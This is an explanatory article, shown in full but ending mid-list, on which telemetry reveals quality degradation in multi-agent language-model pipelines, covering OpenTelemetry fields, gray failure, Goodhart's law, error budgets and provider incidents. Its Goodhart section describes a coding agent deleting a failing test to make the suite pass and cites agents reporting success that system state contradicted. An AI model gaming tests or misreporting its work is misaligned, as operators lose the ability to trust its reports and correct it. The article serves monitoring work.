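# Which telemetry reveals degradation in multi-agent AI pipelines

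## What a multi-agent pipeline records about itself, and what counts as degradation

In a multi-agent pipeline, several language-model agents pass work to one another to complete a task, with little human involvement between steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a large language model inside software that runs a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a file editor or a web search, observes the outcome, and repeats the loop. In many pipelines one agent, the orchestrator, divides the work and assigns the parts to other agents, the subagents.

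The operator of a busy pipeline cannot read everything it produces, so they watch signals instead. A signal is any quantity or record available while the pipeline runs, such as task counts, error rates, costs, and logs. Most signals describe how the pipeline is running, but the operator mainly wants to know whether the work is good. How well signals can indicate this depends on what the pipeline records about itself and on what counts as degradation.

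### One task through an example pipeline

In an invented example, a pipeline of seven agents works through a queue of software tasks for an online shop. A planner (the orchestrator) splits each task into parts, and four coding agents write the parts in parallel. A reviewer reads the combined change and either approves it or sends it back, and a merging agent adds approved changes to the shop's main codebase.

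One task in the queue is to add missing refunds to the spreadsheet of the month's orders that the shop's accountant downloads. They should appear as negative amounts so that the monthly total matches the bank statement. The planner gives the database query to the first coding agent, the spreadsheet layout to the second, the tests to the third and the help page to the fourth.

The first coding agent selects refunds by the date of the original order. An order paid in January and refunded in February lowers January's total, and neither month matches the bank. The third agent's test passes because it uses an order paid and refunded in the same month. The reviewer approves the change and the merging agent merges it. The queue marks the task complete after fourteen minutes, and the accountant finds the mistake five weeks later.

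OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines telemetry as the data a system emits about its behaviour, in the form of metrics, logs and traces. The usual vocabulary for this data comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own running. Metrics are numbers aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests that ended in an error. A log is a timestamped message, which need not belong to any particular request. A trace records the path of a single request through the system. It consists of spans, each of which covers one timed unit of work and carries descriptive fields called attributes. The root span covers the request from start to finish, and the other spans nest beneath it.

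In the example pipeline, each task produces one trace. The refund task's trace contains 80 spans: one for the whole workflow, seven for agents, 40 for model calls and 32 for tool calls.

| Span | Work assigned | Model calls | Tool calls | Duration (min:s) | Tokens in / out (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_workflow` (root) | The whole task | 40 | 32 | 14:00 | 840 / 37 |
| `invoke_agent` planner | Split the task, collect the parts | 2 | 0 | 9:30 | 14 / 2 |
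| `invoke_agent` coder 1 | Database query | 9 | 8 | 6:10 | 210 / 9 |
| `invoke_agent` coder 2 | Spreadsheet layout | 6 | 5 | 4:05 | 120 / 6 |
| `invoke_agent` coder 3 | Tests | 12 | 11 | 8:40 | 330 / 14 |
| `invoke_agent` coder 4 | Help page | 3 | 2 | 1:55 | 30 / 2 |
| `invoke_agent` reviewer | Read and approve the change | 5 | 4 | 3:10 | 95 / 3 |
| `invoke_agent` merger | Merge the change | 3 | 2 | 1:20 | 41 / 1 |

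(The root row adds up the calls and tokens of all seven agents. Each agent's row counts only its own.)

The four coder spans sit inside the planner's span because the planner called those agents and waited for them, which is also why it made only two model calls in nine and a half minutes. Honeycomb, which sells observability software, advises having the calling agent emit the `invoke_agent` span and each called agent emit its own model and tool spans under its own name, so that every handoff is visible in the trace. The root span follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which reserve `invoke_workflow` for a process that groups several agents' work.

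None of the 80 spans records an error. Only the "work assigned" column gives any hint of where the mistake lies, and it is the only column that would be missing from a trace with default settings.

### What the standard fields hold

Early tools each invented their own names for these things, so OpenTelemetry maintains semantic conventions for generative AI, a shared list of span names and fields. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model and tool calls. The only fields required on every model call are the kind of operation and the provider. The class of error is also required if the call ends in an error. Most other fields are recommended, or required only when the information exists.

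| Span | Standard metadata | Only if the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Workflow name, class of error | Input and output messages |
| Agent | Agent name, identifier and version, model, tokens | Instructions, messages |
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model that answered, tokens, reason for stopping, sampling settings | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| Tool call | Tool name and type, call identifier, class of error | Arguments, result |

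The right-hand column holds nearly everything a person would need to judge the work. OpenTelemetry doesn't record this content by default because prompts and answers are bulky and often contain personal data. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive material, its conventions recommend storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough that uses the coding assistant in the editor VS Code, describes content capture as a separate setting that the user switches on. Without it, the trace shows that coder 1 took 6 minutes and 10 seconds and used 219,000 tokens, but not the query it wrote.

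The conventions are also unfinished. Their status is "Development", and the project moved them into their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the vendor TrueFoundry's blog, reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Field names have changed too. OpenTelemetry's field list, *Gen AI*, marks `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` as deprecated in favour of `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, so a dashboard that still adds up the old field after an upgrade could show a false sharp drop in token use.

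Support varies between products too. According to the walkthrough, VS Code's assistant emits traces, metrics and events, while OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code emit metrics and log events, with Claude Code's traces still in beta. Pipelines built from different products will not all produce a tree like the one above, and even a supported framework records spans only for the operations that someone has instrumented.

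A few of the standard fields give indirect evidence of quality. A stopping reason of `length` means that the model reached its output limit, which often cuts the answer off. A mismatch between the model requested and the model that answered can reveal a substitution. The agent's version, if the operator keeps it up to date, helps show when a prompt or configuration changed. But no standard field records whether the result was right, whether the planner's subtasks add up to the whole task, whether a subagent did the subtask it received, whether a test would fail on wrong code, or whether somebody undid the change a week later.

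OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* does define an event for recording a verdict, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which holds the name of an evaluation, a score, a label such as "correct" or "incorrect", and an explanation. Where possible, the event is attached to the span it evaluates. OpenTelemetry provides only the format, as Wang points out. A person, a test or a tool that scores traces with a model has to supply the verdict. Nobody had set up an evaluator for the refund task, so its trace contains no such event.

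Switching on content capture would not have been enough on its own to reveal the fault in the refund task. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs and concludes that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. It distinguishes the structured part of a log, such as span types, model identifiers and parent–child relations, from the largely unstructured text that agents produce as they work. In the refund task, full capture would have stored the faulty query a few spans away from the sentence about matching the bank statement. Someone would still have had to read both and know that a bank dates a refund by the day the money moves.

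### Degradation and what resembles it

Degradation is a fall in the correctness, usefulness or safety of a pipeline's results, compared with its earlier results on the same kind of task. A coding pipeline has degraded if its agents start leaving passwords in otherwise working code, or start writing correct code that is too tangled for the team to maintain.

By this definition, the refund mistake is not yet evidence of degradation, because the pipeline may always have got one such task in ten wrong. To tell whether performance has fallen, the operator needs a baseline, meaning the values observed while the pipeline was working well on a given kind of task. Let *q* be the share of completed tasks of one kind whose results pass a careful check. Degradation means that *q* has dropped below its baseline for that kind.

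The restriction to one kind of task matters because the overall share of sound results also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the example pipeline produces sound results for 90% of bug fixes and 60% of new features. With a queue of 80% bug fixes, the overall share is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%. If the shop then plans a big release and bug fixes shrink to 40% of the queue, the overall share falls to 72%, although the pipeline handles each kind of task as well as before. A queue that fills up with easy tasks can also hide a real decline.

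Ordinary variation between runs is harder to rule out. Language models usually draw their output at random from likely continuations, so the same task can succeed on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Fixing the random seed does not fully prevent this. OpenTelemetry's description of the seed field says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to return the same result.

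If 90% of bug fixes are normally sound, a week with 50 fixes should produce 45 sound ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.1. A week with 42 sound fixes (84%) is therefore unremarkable. With 500 fixes, the standard deviation is about 6.7, so 420 sound fixes, also 84%, is more than four standard deviations below the expected 450. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but one misleading help file in the codebase can spoil a dozen tasks in the same week, so the real variation is probably wider.

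An outage differs from degradation and is usually more visible. The model provider refuses requests, or the queue stops moving. Error fields fill up and output drops, though the remaining output may be as good as ever. Site reliability engineers have long watched for such trouble using the "four golden signals" of latency, traffic, errors and saturation. Degradation can occur without an outage. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always add black shoes to a customer's cart when the customer clicks to add them.

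Failures on tasks the system could never do don't count as degradation, because its performance on them hasn't declined. If the example pipeline has no login for the shop's payment processor, every task that needs one has failed since the first day. A burst of such tasks will raise the overall failure rate. An operator who mistakes this for degradation will look for a recent change to the pipeline and find none. The remedy is to send those tasks to a person or give the agents a login.

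### Gray failure

Engineers of large cloud systems met a version of the refund problem well before anyone built pipelines from language-model agents. In 2017 Peng Huang and six colleagues published a short paper on what they called gray failure, based on experience with Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Gray failure* (2017), a review of that paper, quotes its account of component failures whose symptoms are "fairly subtle and thus defy quick and definitive detection". In such failures, which include random packet loss and unreliable storage reads and writes, the component keeps running but works poorly.

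Such a fault does damage because it goes undetected. Cloud systems keep spare components to take over from broken ones, but *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) explains that the spares are useful only if something detects the break. Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, a conference talk on the Azure cases, argue that the key feature is differential observability, meaning that the system's failure detectors may register nothing while the applications that depend on it have problems. In an example from The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), probes running inside a datacenter show the service as fully healthy, while users outside have spent the last hour trying to get requests through an overloaded firewall.

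A detector's reports can differ from what users experience. If the detector reports a failure and users notice it too, it is an outage and someone is alerted. If the detector reports a failure but users notice nothing, either the alarm was false or backup components took over. In a gray failure, the detector reports that the system is healthy while users are stuck. Gray failure is a common cause of silent failure, in which no error or alert reaches a person who could act on it.

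In the refund task, the user is the accountant, and the detector is the error field on 80 spans, together with any alerts that depend on it. The two often disagree when the agents are language models. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, the error field should match an error code from the provider or client library, the name of a software exception, or a similar identifier, such as a timeout, a rejected security certificate, or the code 500, which a web server returns when it breaks down. These all describe failures to deliver an answer, and a model that gives a wrong answer has still delivered one. Its server returns the same success code for the faulty refund query as for a correct one, quite possibly with the same stopping reason and a similar number of tokens.

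Some bad work does raise errors. Code that will not run tends to fail as soon as an agent tries to run it. But whether the span shows an error depends largely on how the tool was written. A test tool that finds two failing tests and returns a list of them has worked as intended, so its span may well show no error. The failures would be in the result field, which default settings leave out.

Wrong answers also travel further between agents than bad values do in ordinary software. A function that expects a date and receives a name will usually crash, which leaves a record of the error. An agent will accept almost any text that looks plausible. The reviewer received a tidy change with passing tests, which looked just like a sound one in form. Automatic retries do not help here, since they normally start when a call fails, and no call failed.

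Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) lists three failures that predefined alerts tend to miss: a wrong answer, a retrieval tool that fetches the wrong document, and a prompt change that triples token spending. Honeycomb sells a product meant to catch such failures, and its examples are not equally strong. Tripled spending shows up in the standard token metrics, so a threshold set on them will catch it, but those metrics may not change at all when the answer or the document is wrong.

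Inside a multi-agent pipeline, the same disagreement can arise at every handoff, because each agent is a user of the one before it. Coder 3 based its tests on the planner's description of the task, and the merging agent relied on the reviewer's approval. Wang and colleagues treat communication between agents as a separate place to log, alongside the overall run and individual calls. In a default trace, the `invoke_agent` span for coder 1 records that the planner handed over some work and how long the work took, but not whether the planner mentioned the bank statement.

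## What a signal must do to reveal degradation

Suppose the reviewer in the example pipeline normally sends back 10% of changes, and one week it sends back 20%. The operator may conclude that the coding agents have got worse. That conclusion rests on four premises, each of which is a condition on the signal:

- *Responsiveness*: degradation moves the signal. If the reviewer cannot recognise a refund query that uses the wrong date, its send-back rate stays at 10% however many such queries the coders write.
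- *Specificity*: little else moves the signal. The rate could also double because somebody gave the reviewer a stricter prompt, or because the week's tasks were harder.
- *Independence*: the agents cannot move the signal without changing the work. If reassuring comments make the reviewer more lenient, the coders can lower the rate without writing better code.
- *Timeliness*: someone who can act sees the signal in time. A doubled rate does little good on a dashboard that nobody opens until the end of the month.

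When a signal moves, the operator has to rule out explanations other than degradation, so specificity matters most. Responsiveness matters most when the signal stays flat, because a flat signal is reassuring only if degradation would have changed it.

### How many runs it takes to see a fall

No signal responds to every kind of degradation. A test suite, for example, may catch crashes but miss tangled code. Responsiveness therefore makes sense as a condition only for a particular fault. The size of the response also matters, because results vary from run to run even without a fault.

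A standard formula, which Select Statistics uses in its online calculator, gives the number of runs needed to tell two success rates apart:

n per side = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the baseline success rate and p₂ is the rate after the fault. The operator needs n checked runs from before the change and n from after it. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the assumed size.

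Suppose a faulty tool lowers success from 90% to 70%, but only in the tenth of tasks that use it. The overall rate falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 88%. Detecting that drop takes 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.02², or about 3,840 runs per group. Comparing only tasks that use the tool takes 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.2², or about 59 per group. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* lists 64 for the same pair of rates, which is close enough for planning.

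To collect 59 runs of the affected kind, the operator has to wait for about 590 runs in all. At 100 tasks a day, that takes six days instead of more than five weeks. The amount of checking falls even more, because an operator who already suspects the tool can check 59 results on each side of the comparison and ignore the rest.

The overall rate performs so badly because the healthy tasks dilute a 20-point fall to 2 points. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes the same relationship for trials of teaching methods, where halving the effect quadruples the sample.

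### Splitting the signal, and what it costs

Operators rarely know in advance which part of the traffic a fault will hit, so they should split signals by task type, version and customer. Faults tend to follow these divisions because different tasks use different tools, a new prompt or model affects every run that uses it, and customers differ in their data and settings. Splitting by version and customer also helps when several partial faults start at different times, as in the regression of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code.

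Splitting a metric by the wrong variable makes degradation harder to detect. If the operator splits success rate by customer but the fault depends on which tool is used, every customer's rate may fall from 90% to 88%, with fewer runs behind each figure than before the split.

More segments also mean more comparisons, which produce more false alarms. With ten segments and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, every time the operator runs the tests. A stricter threshold of 0.5% per segment brings the total back to about 5%. This replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.81 and raises the requirement in each segment from 59 runs a side to about 100, or 1,000 a side in all if the segments are equal. That is still fewer than the undivided rate requires. With 100 equal segments, the same correction requires about 140 runs a side in each, or 14,000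 a side in all, which is far more than the undivided rate requires.

A few broad segments therefore work better than many narrow ones. Google's *Implementing SLOs* warns that customers who send very few requests will show either perfect or very low availability, depending on whether they hit a failure. For large systems, Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends sorting request types into five buckets with similar requirements instead of setting separate targets for each type.

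### Noisy signals in combination

Even a responsive signal may move for harmless reasons. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic et al.) describes this problem with automatic anomaly detection at Google, where a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a failure.

False alarms matter more when degradation is rare. Suppose a pipeline degrades in 5 weeks out of 100, and a signal raises an alarm in 90% of the bad weeks and 10% of the good ones. Over 100 weeks, it gives 4.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones on average, so about two in three are false. In *My Philosophy on Alerting*, which draws on seven years of on-call work at Google, Ewaschuk calls alerts that are less than 50% accurate "broken".

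That rule makes sense for alarms that wake people up, but it's too strict for deciding which tasks deserve a closer look. Suppose a second signal has the same error rates as the first, and their errors are unrelated. Both signals will move in about 4 bad weeks and 1 good one, so about four in five joint alarms are real. However, the combination misses 19% of bad weeks, while one signal alone misses 10%. The combination also loses most of its advantage if the same harmless events move both signals, as a batch of large tasks would with token use and duration.

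### Goodhart's law as a failure of independence

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The economist Charles Goodhart was originally writing about monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples in the table come from the invented pipeline.

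| Mechanism | How the link breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks luck | The operator tries ten planner prompts on the same 50 tasks and keeps the winner, whose lead is partly chance |
| Extremal | The signal reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds | Short changes tend to be sound, so the operator demands ever shorter ones, until the coders leave out error handling |
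| Causal | An intervention changes the signal but not the work | Careful reviews take longer, so the operator sets a three-minute minimum, and the reviewer just waits |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals acts on the signal | A coder whose instructions are to get the tests passing deletes the failing test |

In each case the metric overstates the quality of the work. The independence condition mainly guards against the adversarial case, in which a model actively manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this case out of its experiments because its models were too weak to manipulate a measure. A coding agent with write access to the tests can do so today without being sophisticated. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents often reported success when the state of the system showed otherwise.

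The mathematics supports a more moderate requirement than strict independence, which could leave operators with no usable signals because they put pressure on every measure they care about. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the signal as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the discrepancy between M and G, and work out what happens to G when someone selects for ever higher values of M.

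If G and ξ both follow normal distributions, and G varies more than ξ, then the expected value of G keeps rising. For a high threshold m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ, and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the goal rises by 0.8 for each unit that the threshold rises. Yet the correlation between M and G among the selected cases falls towards zero, so the signal becomes useless for ranking the best results. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of the law. In the weak form, the goal stalls below its maximum.

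The strong form appears in their second case, where extreme discrepancies are far more common than extreme values of the goal G and tend to occur when G is low. Selecting for a higher M then drives the expected value of G towards its minimum.

This suggests that an operator should ask how large an error an agent can introduce with little effort. A test suite that the coders cannot edit will have gaps, but pushing for more passes will probably still improve the code. If the coders can delete tests, they can raise the pass rate to 100% in one action, regardless of the code's quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies as a possible defence, though they leave the method to future work. A simple version is to plot the pass rate beside the number of tests, because a rising pass rate means much less if the number of tests is falling.

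### Error budgets and burn-rate alerts

Site reliability engineers have a well-developed method for deciding when to interrupt someone over a falling success rate. It starts with a service level indicator, which Google recommends defining as the number of good events divided by all events. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator, and the error budget is the share of bad events the target allows. With an objective of 99.9%, a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks has a budget of 3,000 errors, so an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it.

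The burn rate measures how fast errors are using up the budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly to the end of the period. Google suggests paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour. Thirty days are 720 hours, so the burn rate is 0.02 × 720, or 14.4, which for a 99.9% objective means an error rate of 1.44%. Google also suggests a page for 5% in six hours (a burn rate of 6), but only a ticket for the next working day for 10% in three days (a burn rate of 1). Its preferred rules also require the same burn rate over a recent window one-twelfth as long, so that the alert stops soon after the errors do.

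These thresholds work poorly for a pipeline that normally gets one task in ten wrong. Google points out that with a 90% objective, the one-hour alert can never fire, because a total outage has a burn rate of only 10. Suppose the example pipeline has an objective of 85%, and a fault lowers success from 90% to 70% on all tasks. The error rate is then 30% against an allowance of 15%, so the burn rate is 2, which is enough for a ticket but not a page. If the fault affects only a tenth of tasks, the overall error rate is 12%, and no alert fires. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter article on Google's practice, Malesevic and Heiser acknowledge that one fixed threshold rarely suits a product with many kinds of workload.

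Low traffic creates the opposite problem. If a service with a 99.9% objective receives 10 requests an hour, one failure gives an hourly error rate of 10%, which is a burn rate of 100 and enough to page someone. Google suggests adding artificial requests to steady the rate. The equivalent for agents is a canary task, which has a known correct result and which the operator runs through the live pipeline at intervals. But if a fault affects real tasks but not the canary tasks, the canary successes will lower the combined error rate and may hide the fault. The operator should therefore track the error rates for real and canary tasks separately.

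### When nobody knows yet whether the work was good

This arithmetic assumes that someone or something can mark each event good or bad soon after it happens. A web server does this automatically when it returns an error code, but it can also return a success code with the wrong content. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* counts that as an error and notes that only end-to-end tests can detect it.

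Google suggests two ways to measure a data pipeline's correctness. Engineers can feed in data with known outputs or recompute a sample of results by a separate, usually more resource-intensive method. The test data has to resemble real work, and a separate method may not exist when the task is to write new code.

The refund task badly violates the assumption. A 30-day budget period would have ended before the accountant found the mistake, so the mistake would not have been counted against that period's budget.

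*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes error budgets for agents' decisions. The budget is (1 − SLO) × the number of decisions, so a service-level objective (SLO) of 95% over 2,000 decisions allows 100 bad ones. Hallucinated actions, policy breaches and cost overruns all count against it, and the agents receive more autonomy while plenty of budget remains. An operator can count cost overruns almost at once, but a hallucinated action doesn't count until somebody notices it. A pipeline with poor checks could therefore have plenty of budget left and receive more autonomy because its errors go unnoticed.

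A budget of this kind needs to be read alongside the share of decisions that anyone has checked. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) similarly recommends that service contracts for agents specify how to measure validation coverage. If people check 100 randomly chosen decisions out of 2,000 and find 90 sound, the estimated success rate is 90%, plus or minus about six percentage points. Automatic scores can cover the rest if the operator uses the human checks to correct for the scores' error rates.

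The main objection to insisting on timeliness is that verdicts that arrive too late to prevent harm can still help the operator test the faster signals. Google recommends comparing daily budget losses with support tickets, and describes one day with 40 tickets and no budget loss. A mismatch like that may mean that the indicator misses something users care about. The accountant's discovery could serve the same purpose if the operator checked whether any signal had moved when the agents wrote the query.

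### Why SRE practice alerts on symptoms

In SRE, a symptom is what has gone wrong for the user, such as failed customer queries, and a cause is why it went wrong, such as an unreachable database server. Ewaschuk argues for alerting on the symptom. Engineers have to catch it anyway, since it can have causes they never thought of. Alerting on both would produce duplicate alerts that need separate tuning. The cause may also do no harm, for example if another server takes over. *Alerting*, part of the documentation for the monitoring tool Prometheus, gives the same advice.

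Too many alerts can also delay a response, even when each one arrives promptly. Google reports that engineers on its Bigtable storage service once received so many alerts that they often missed the problems that affected users. The team temporarily loosened its latency target and switched off email alerts, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults.

Symptom alerts react to trouble instead of predicting it. Google Cloud's answer to this drawback is to automate the response to failures deep in the system, so that those failures no longer need an alert. Automation works for a crashed server but seldom for a wrong answer, which often raises no error.

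Ewaschuk makes exceptions for alerts on causes when the symptom would disappear in ordinary noise, when the overall figure hides an important distinction, or when the symptom appears too late. These exceptions fit agent pipelines closely. A partial fault that lowers the overall success rate by two percentage points meets the first two conditions, and the refund error meets the third. Operators of agent pipelines therefore have more reason than operators of web services to watch for causes such as a new prompt, a different model version or a missing document source. Such a change seldom justifies waking anyone, but it is a good reason to check a sample of the affected work that day.

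Users' complaints are the most direct signal of symptoms available, and the agents don't write them. At Google, a system called Detectr uses a language model to group reports from customer support, forums and social media into possible outages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it caught problems that ordinary telemetry missed. Detectr depends on users noticing a problem, and they can more easily notice a page that won't load than a refund in the wrong month.

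## Uptime, latency and error rates

Uptime is the share of time a service responds to requests. A service with 99.9% uptime is down for about nine hours a year. Engineers need faster and more detailed measures than a yearly figure. Google advises anyone who can measure only four things about a service to measure latency, traffic, errors and saturation, which it calls the four golden signals. All four also apply to agent pipelines.

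| Signal | What it measures | What it catches in the example pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time taken to answer a request | A slow model provider, a tool that hangs |
| Traffic | Demand on the system | A broken link to the shop's ticket system, so that no tasks arrive |
| Errors | Rate of failed requests | A provider outage, a rate limit, an expired password |
| Saturation | How full the scarcest resource is | A queue that grows faster than the agents clear it |

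Average latency can improve during an outage. An overloaded provider may reject a call within milliseconds, while a successful one takes several seconds, so a burst of rejections lowers the average. Google therefore recommends timing failed and successful requests separately. Averages also hide rare slow calls, which matter more when a task makes many calls. If one model call in 100 is very slow, about a third of tasks with 40 calls, like the refund task, will include at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%).

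A tool call that never returns is hard to spot because it raises no error. It may also be missing from the trace, since tracing software usually exports a span only when the span ends. A time limit fixes this by turning the stuck call into an error.

Retries can hide errors too. Suppose the provider rejects 5% of calls at random and the agents try each call up to four times. Only 0.05⁴ of calls, or one in 160,000, would fail every attempt. The operator would see almost no failed tasks despite the 5% rejection rate, so the error rate should count every attempt.

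Saturation can be a warning sign before anything fails. The refund task read 840,000 tokens in 14 minutes, or 60,000 a minute. If the shop's account allows 300,000 a minute, five such tasks running at once will reach the limit, and the provider will start rejecting calls with the code 429 ("too many requests"). Google notes that latency often rises before a service reaches capacity, and suggests watching the 99th percentile of response times over a window as short as one minute.

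### How often providers fail, and who notices

Provider outages are common. *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages (Wenbin Wu, 2026), lists 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours at 17 model vendors from January 2025 to mid-October 2026. That is about two per vendor per month, averaging 3.6 hours each. The registry relies on vendors' status pages and postmortems, so it misses any disruptions the vendors did not announce.

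Outages on this scale are visible in people's output. On days with an eight-hour disruption, about a third fewer Ethereum addresses released new trading programs, while programs already in use kept trading.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that serves AI models. Automatic alerts caught 115 of them (74%) before a customer reported anything. About 60% of the incidents began in the software that runs the models, mostly as timeouts or exhausted capacity. The alerts did worse on endpoints with little traffic and where thresholds were too loose.

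The study also reports that the front end sometimes returned a timeout on a long request that the server behind it later completed and recorded as a success. Agents routinely make long requests, and retrying after such a timeout duplicates the work. Microsoft's engineers reduced the problem by keeping connections active, for example by sending the answer in pieces as the model produced it. For one customer, timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests to 0.47% in a month.

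The 74% figure supports the golden signals, but it covers only failures that produced errors. The study's breakdown lists an HTTP error code for each of the 156 incidents. A few involved bad content, such as malformed speech output, which raised an error when software failed to parse it. A well-formed wrong answer would not have entered the sample this way.

### Two routing faults at Anthropic

Two routing faults at Anthropic show how much this matters. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025), a network misconfiguration dropped requests to several Claude models on 14 December 2025. Engineers reversed it, and the incident was over in 78 minutes. In the earlier fault, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025, and those servers answered them. Anthropic corrected the routing 30 days later, on 4 September.

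The August fault was one of three that overlapped. Anthropic's account of them, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), gives these details:

| Fault | Period | Effect | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September; the last platforms received the fix by 18 September | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 |
| Misconfigured servers gave high probability to unlikely tokens | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
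| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | From 25 August; Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Inconsistent quality | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The routing fault first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The fault affected a much smaller share of requests made through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and affecting less than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

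Yet about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many requests. Similarly, if 0.8% of calls in a pipeline go wrong at random, 27% of tasks with 40 calls will contain at least one bad call. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Sticky routing affects fewer tasks than random errors would, but the affected tasks get many bad calls in a row.

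A customer's error rate would have shown little of this. The servers still returned answers, and the standard trace field that records which model answered would probably have matched the model requested, because the fault was in the server's configuration. Some of the corrupted code may have failed its tests and caused extra attempts, but a customer would have had no obvious reason to blame the provider.

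Anthropic's checks also missed the decline. Its benchmarks were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Complaints rose on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

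Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, some of which now run continuously on the live service, and with a check for unexpected characters before deployment. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a critic, Mike Hearn, who thought the company was relying on evaluations when it lacked ordinary unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. His criticism fits the compiler bug best, though that bug appeared intermittently, depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on. It fits the routing fault poorly, because a server can pass every test of its own code and still receive requests meant for another. Catching that fault requires test requests that follow the same route as customers' requests.

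### Silent failures in one assistant

Operators can cause silent failures even when their providers are not at fault. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu designed and runs. The assistant has been in continuous use on a single Mac since March 2026. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses eight model providers, and sends digests and replies over WhatsApp and Discord. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which are small automated tests of whether the code, settings and running system follow the operator's rules.

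Wu included every incident between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, went through a period in which all automated indicators looked healthy, and ended with a full postmortem. The reported silences last from 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage that set off no alert. Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
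|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the computer or operating system | 1, plus parts of others | The Mac's old version of the bash shell disabled a monitoring script's own alarm |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Error lost or stripped of detail | 5 | A used-up free quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
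| Fabrication from polluted input | 4 | An evening digest announced a software release that had not happened |
| Skipped operating step, or a blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler |

In the quota incident, the alerts reached a person but didn't explain the failure. The main provider had become unavailable, and daytime jobs had used up the backup provider's free allowance. The backup's reply included this reason, but one component wrapped the reply in a 502 error, the next discarded the message body, and the last kept only the code and its standard description. The evening digest failed two days in a row, and each alert contained only that code and description.

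### How a malformed character became an industry analysis

Fabrication is the class with no close counterpart in older systems. In the clearest case, a nightly job searched about 290 notes for common themes. A model summarised the notes in batches, then a second pass combined the summaries.

1. One note contained a malformed Unicode character, which crashed the code that was writing a request to the model and left the request cut short.
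2. The adapter, which passes requests on to model providers, rejected the broken request with HTTP 400, the code for a bad request.
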